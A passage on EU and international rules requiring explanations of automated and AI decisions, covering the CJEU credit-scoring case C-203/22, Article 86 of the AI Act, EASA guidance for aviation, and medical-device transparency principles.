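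Customers also have rights under the EU's data protection law, which the Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

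That is contrastive information. A complete list of contrastive explanations would determine all the abductive ones, but the court did not ask for a complete list, and one helpful example of a change gives far less information. The data protection right concerns automated decisions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision based on a system's output.

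The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly, through the sector's own rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, into account when it adopts certain rules for AI safety components under the civil aviation regulation. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for explanations that let users judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. Sufficiency alone would not meet this aim, because a pilot can receive an explanation that is proven sufficient for a wrong recommendation.

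In 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly issued transparency principles for medical devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a model's logic, meaning how it reached a result, "when available". A manufacturer can do this by providing a list of influential features, a rule with 95% precision or a proven explanation. The principles do not require the manufacturer to tell the doctor how often the model gives a different result for patients who fit the same explanation.
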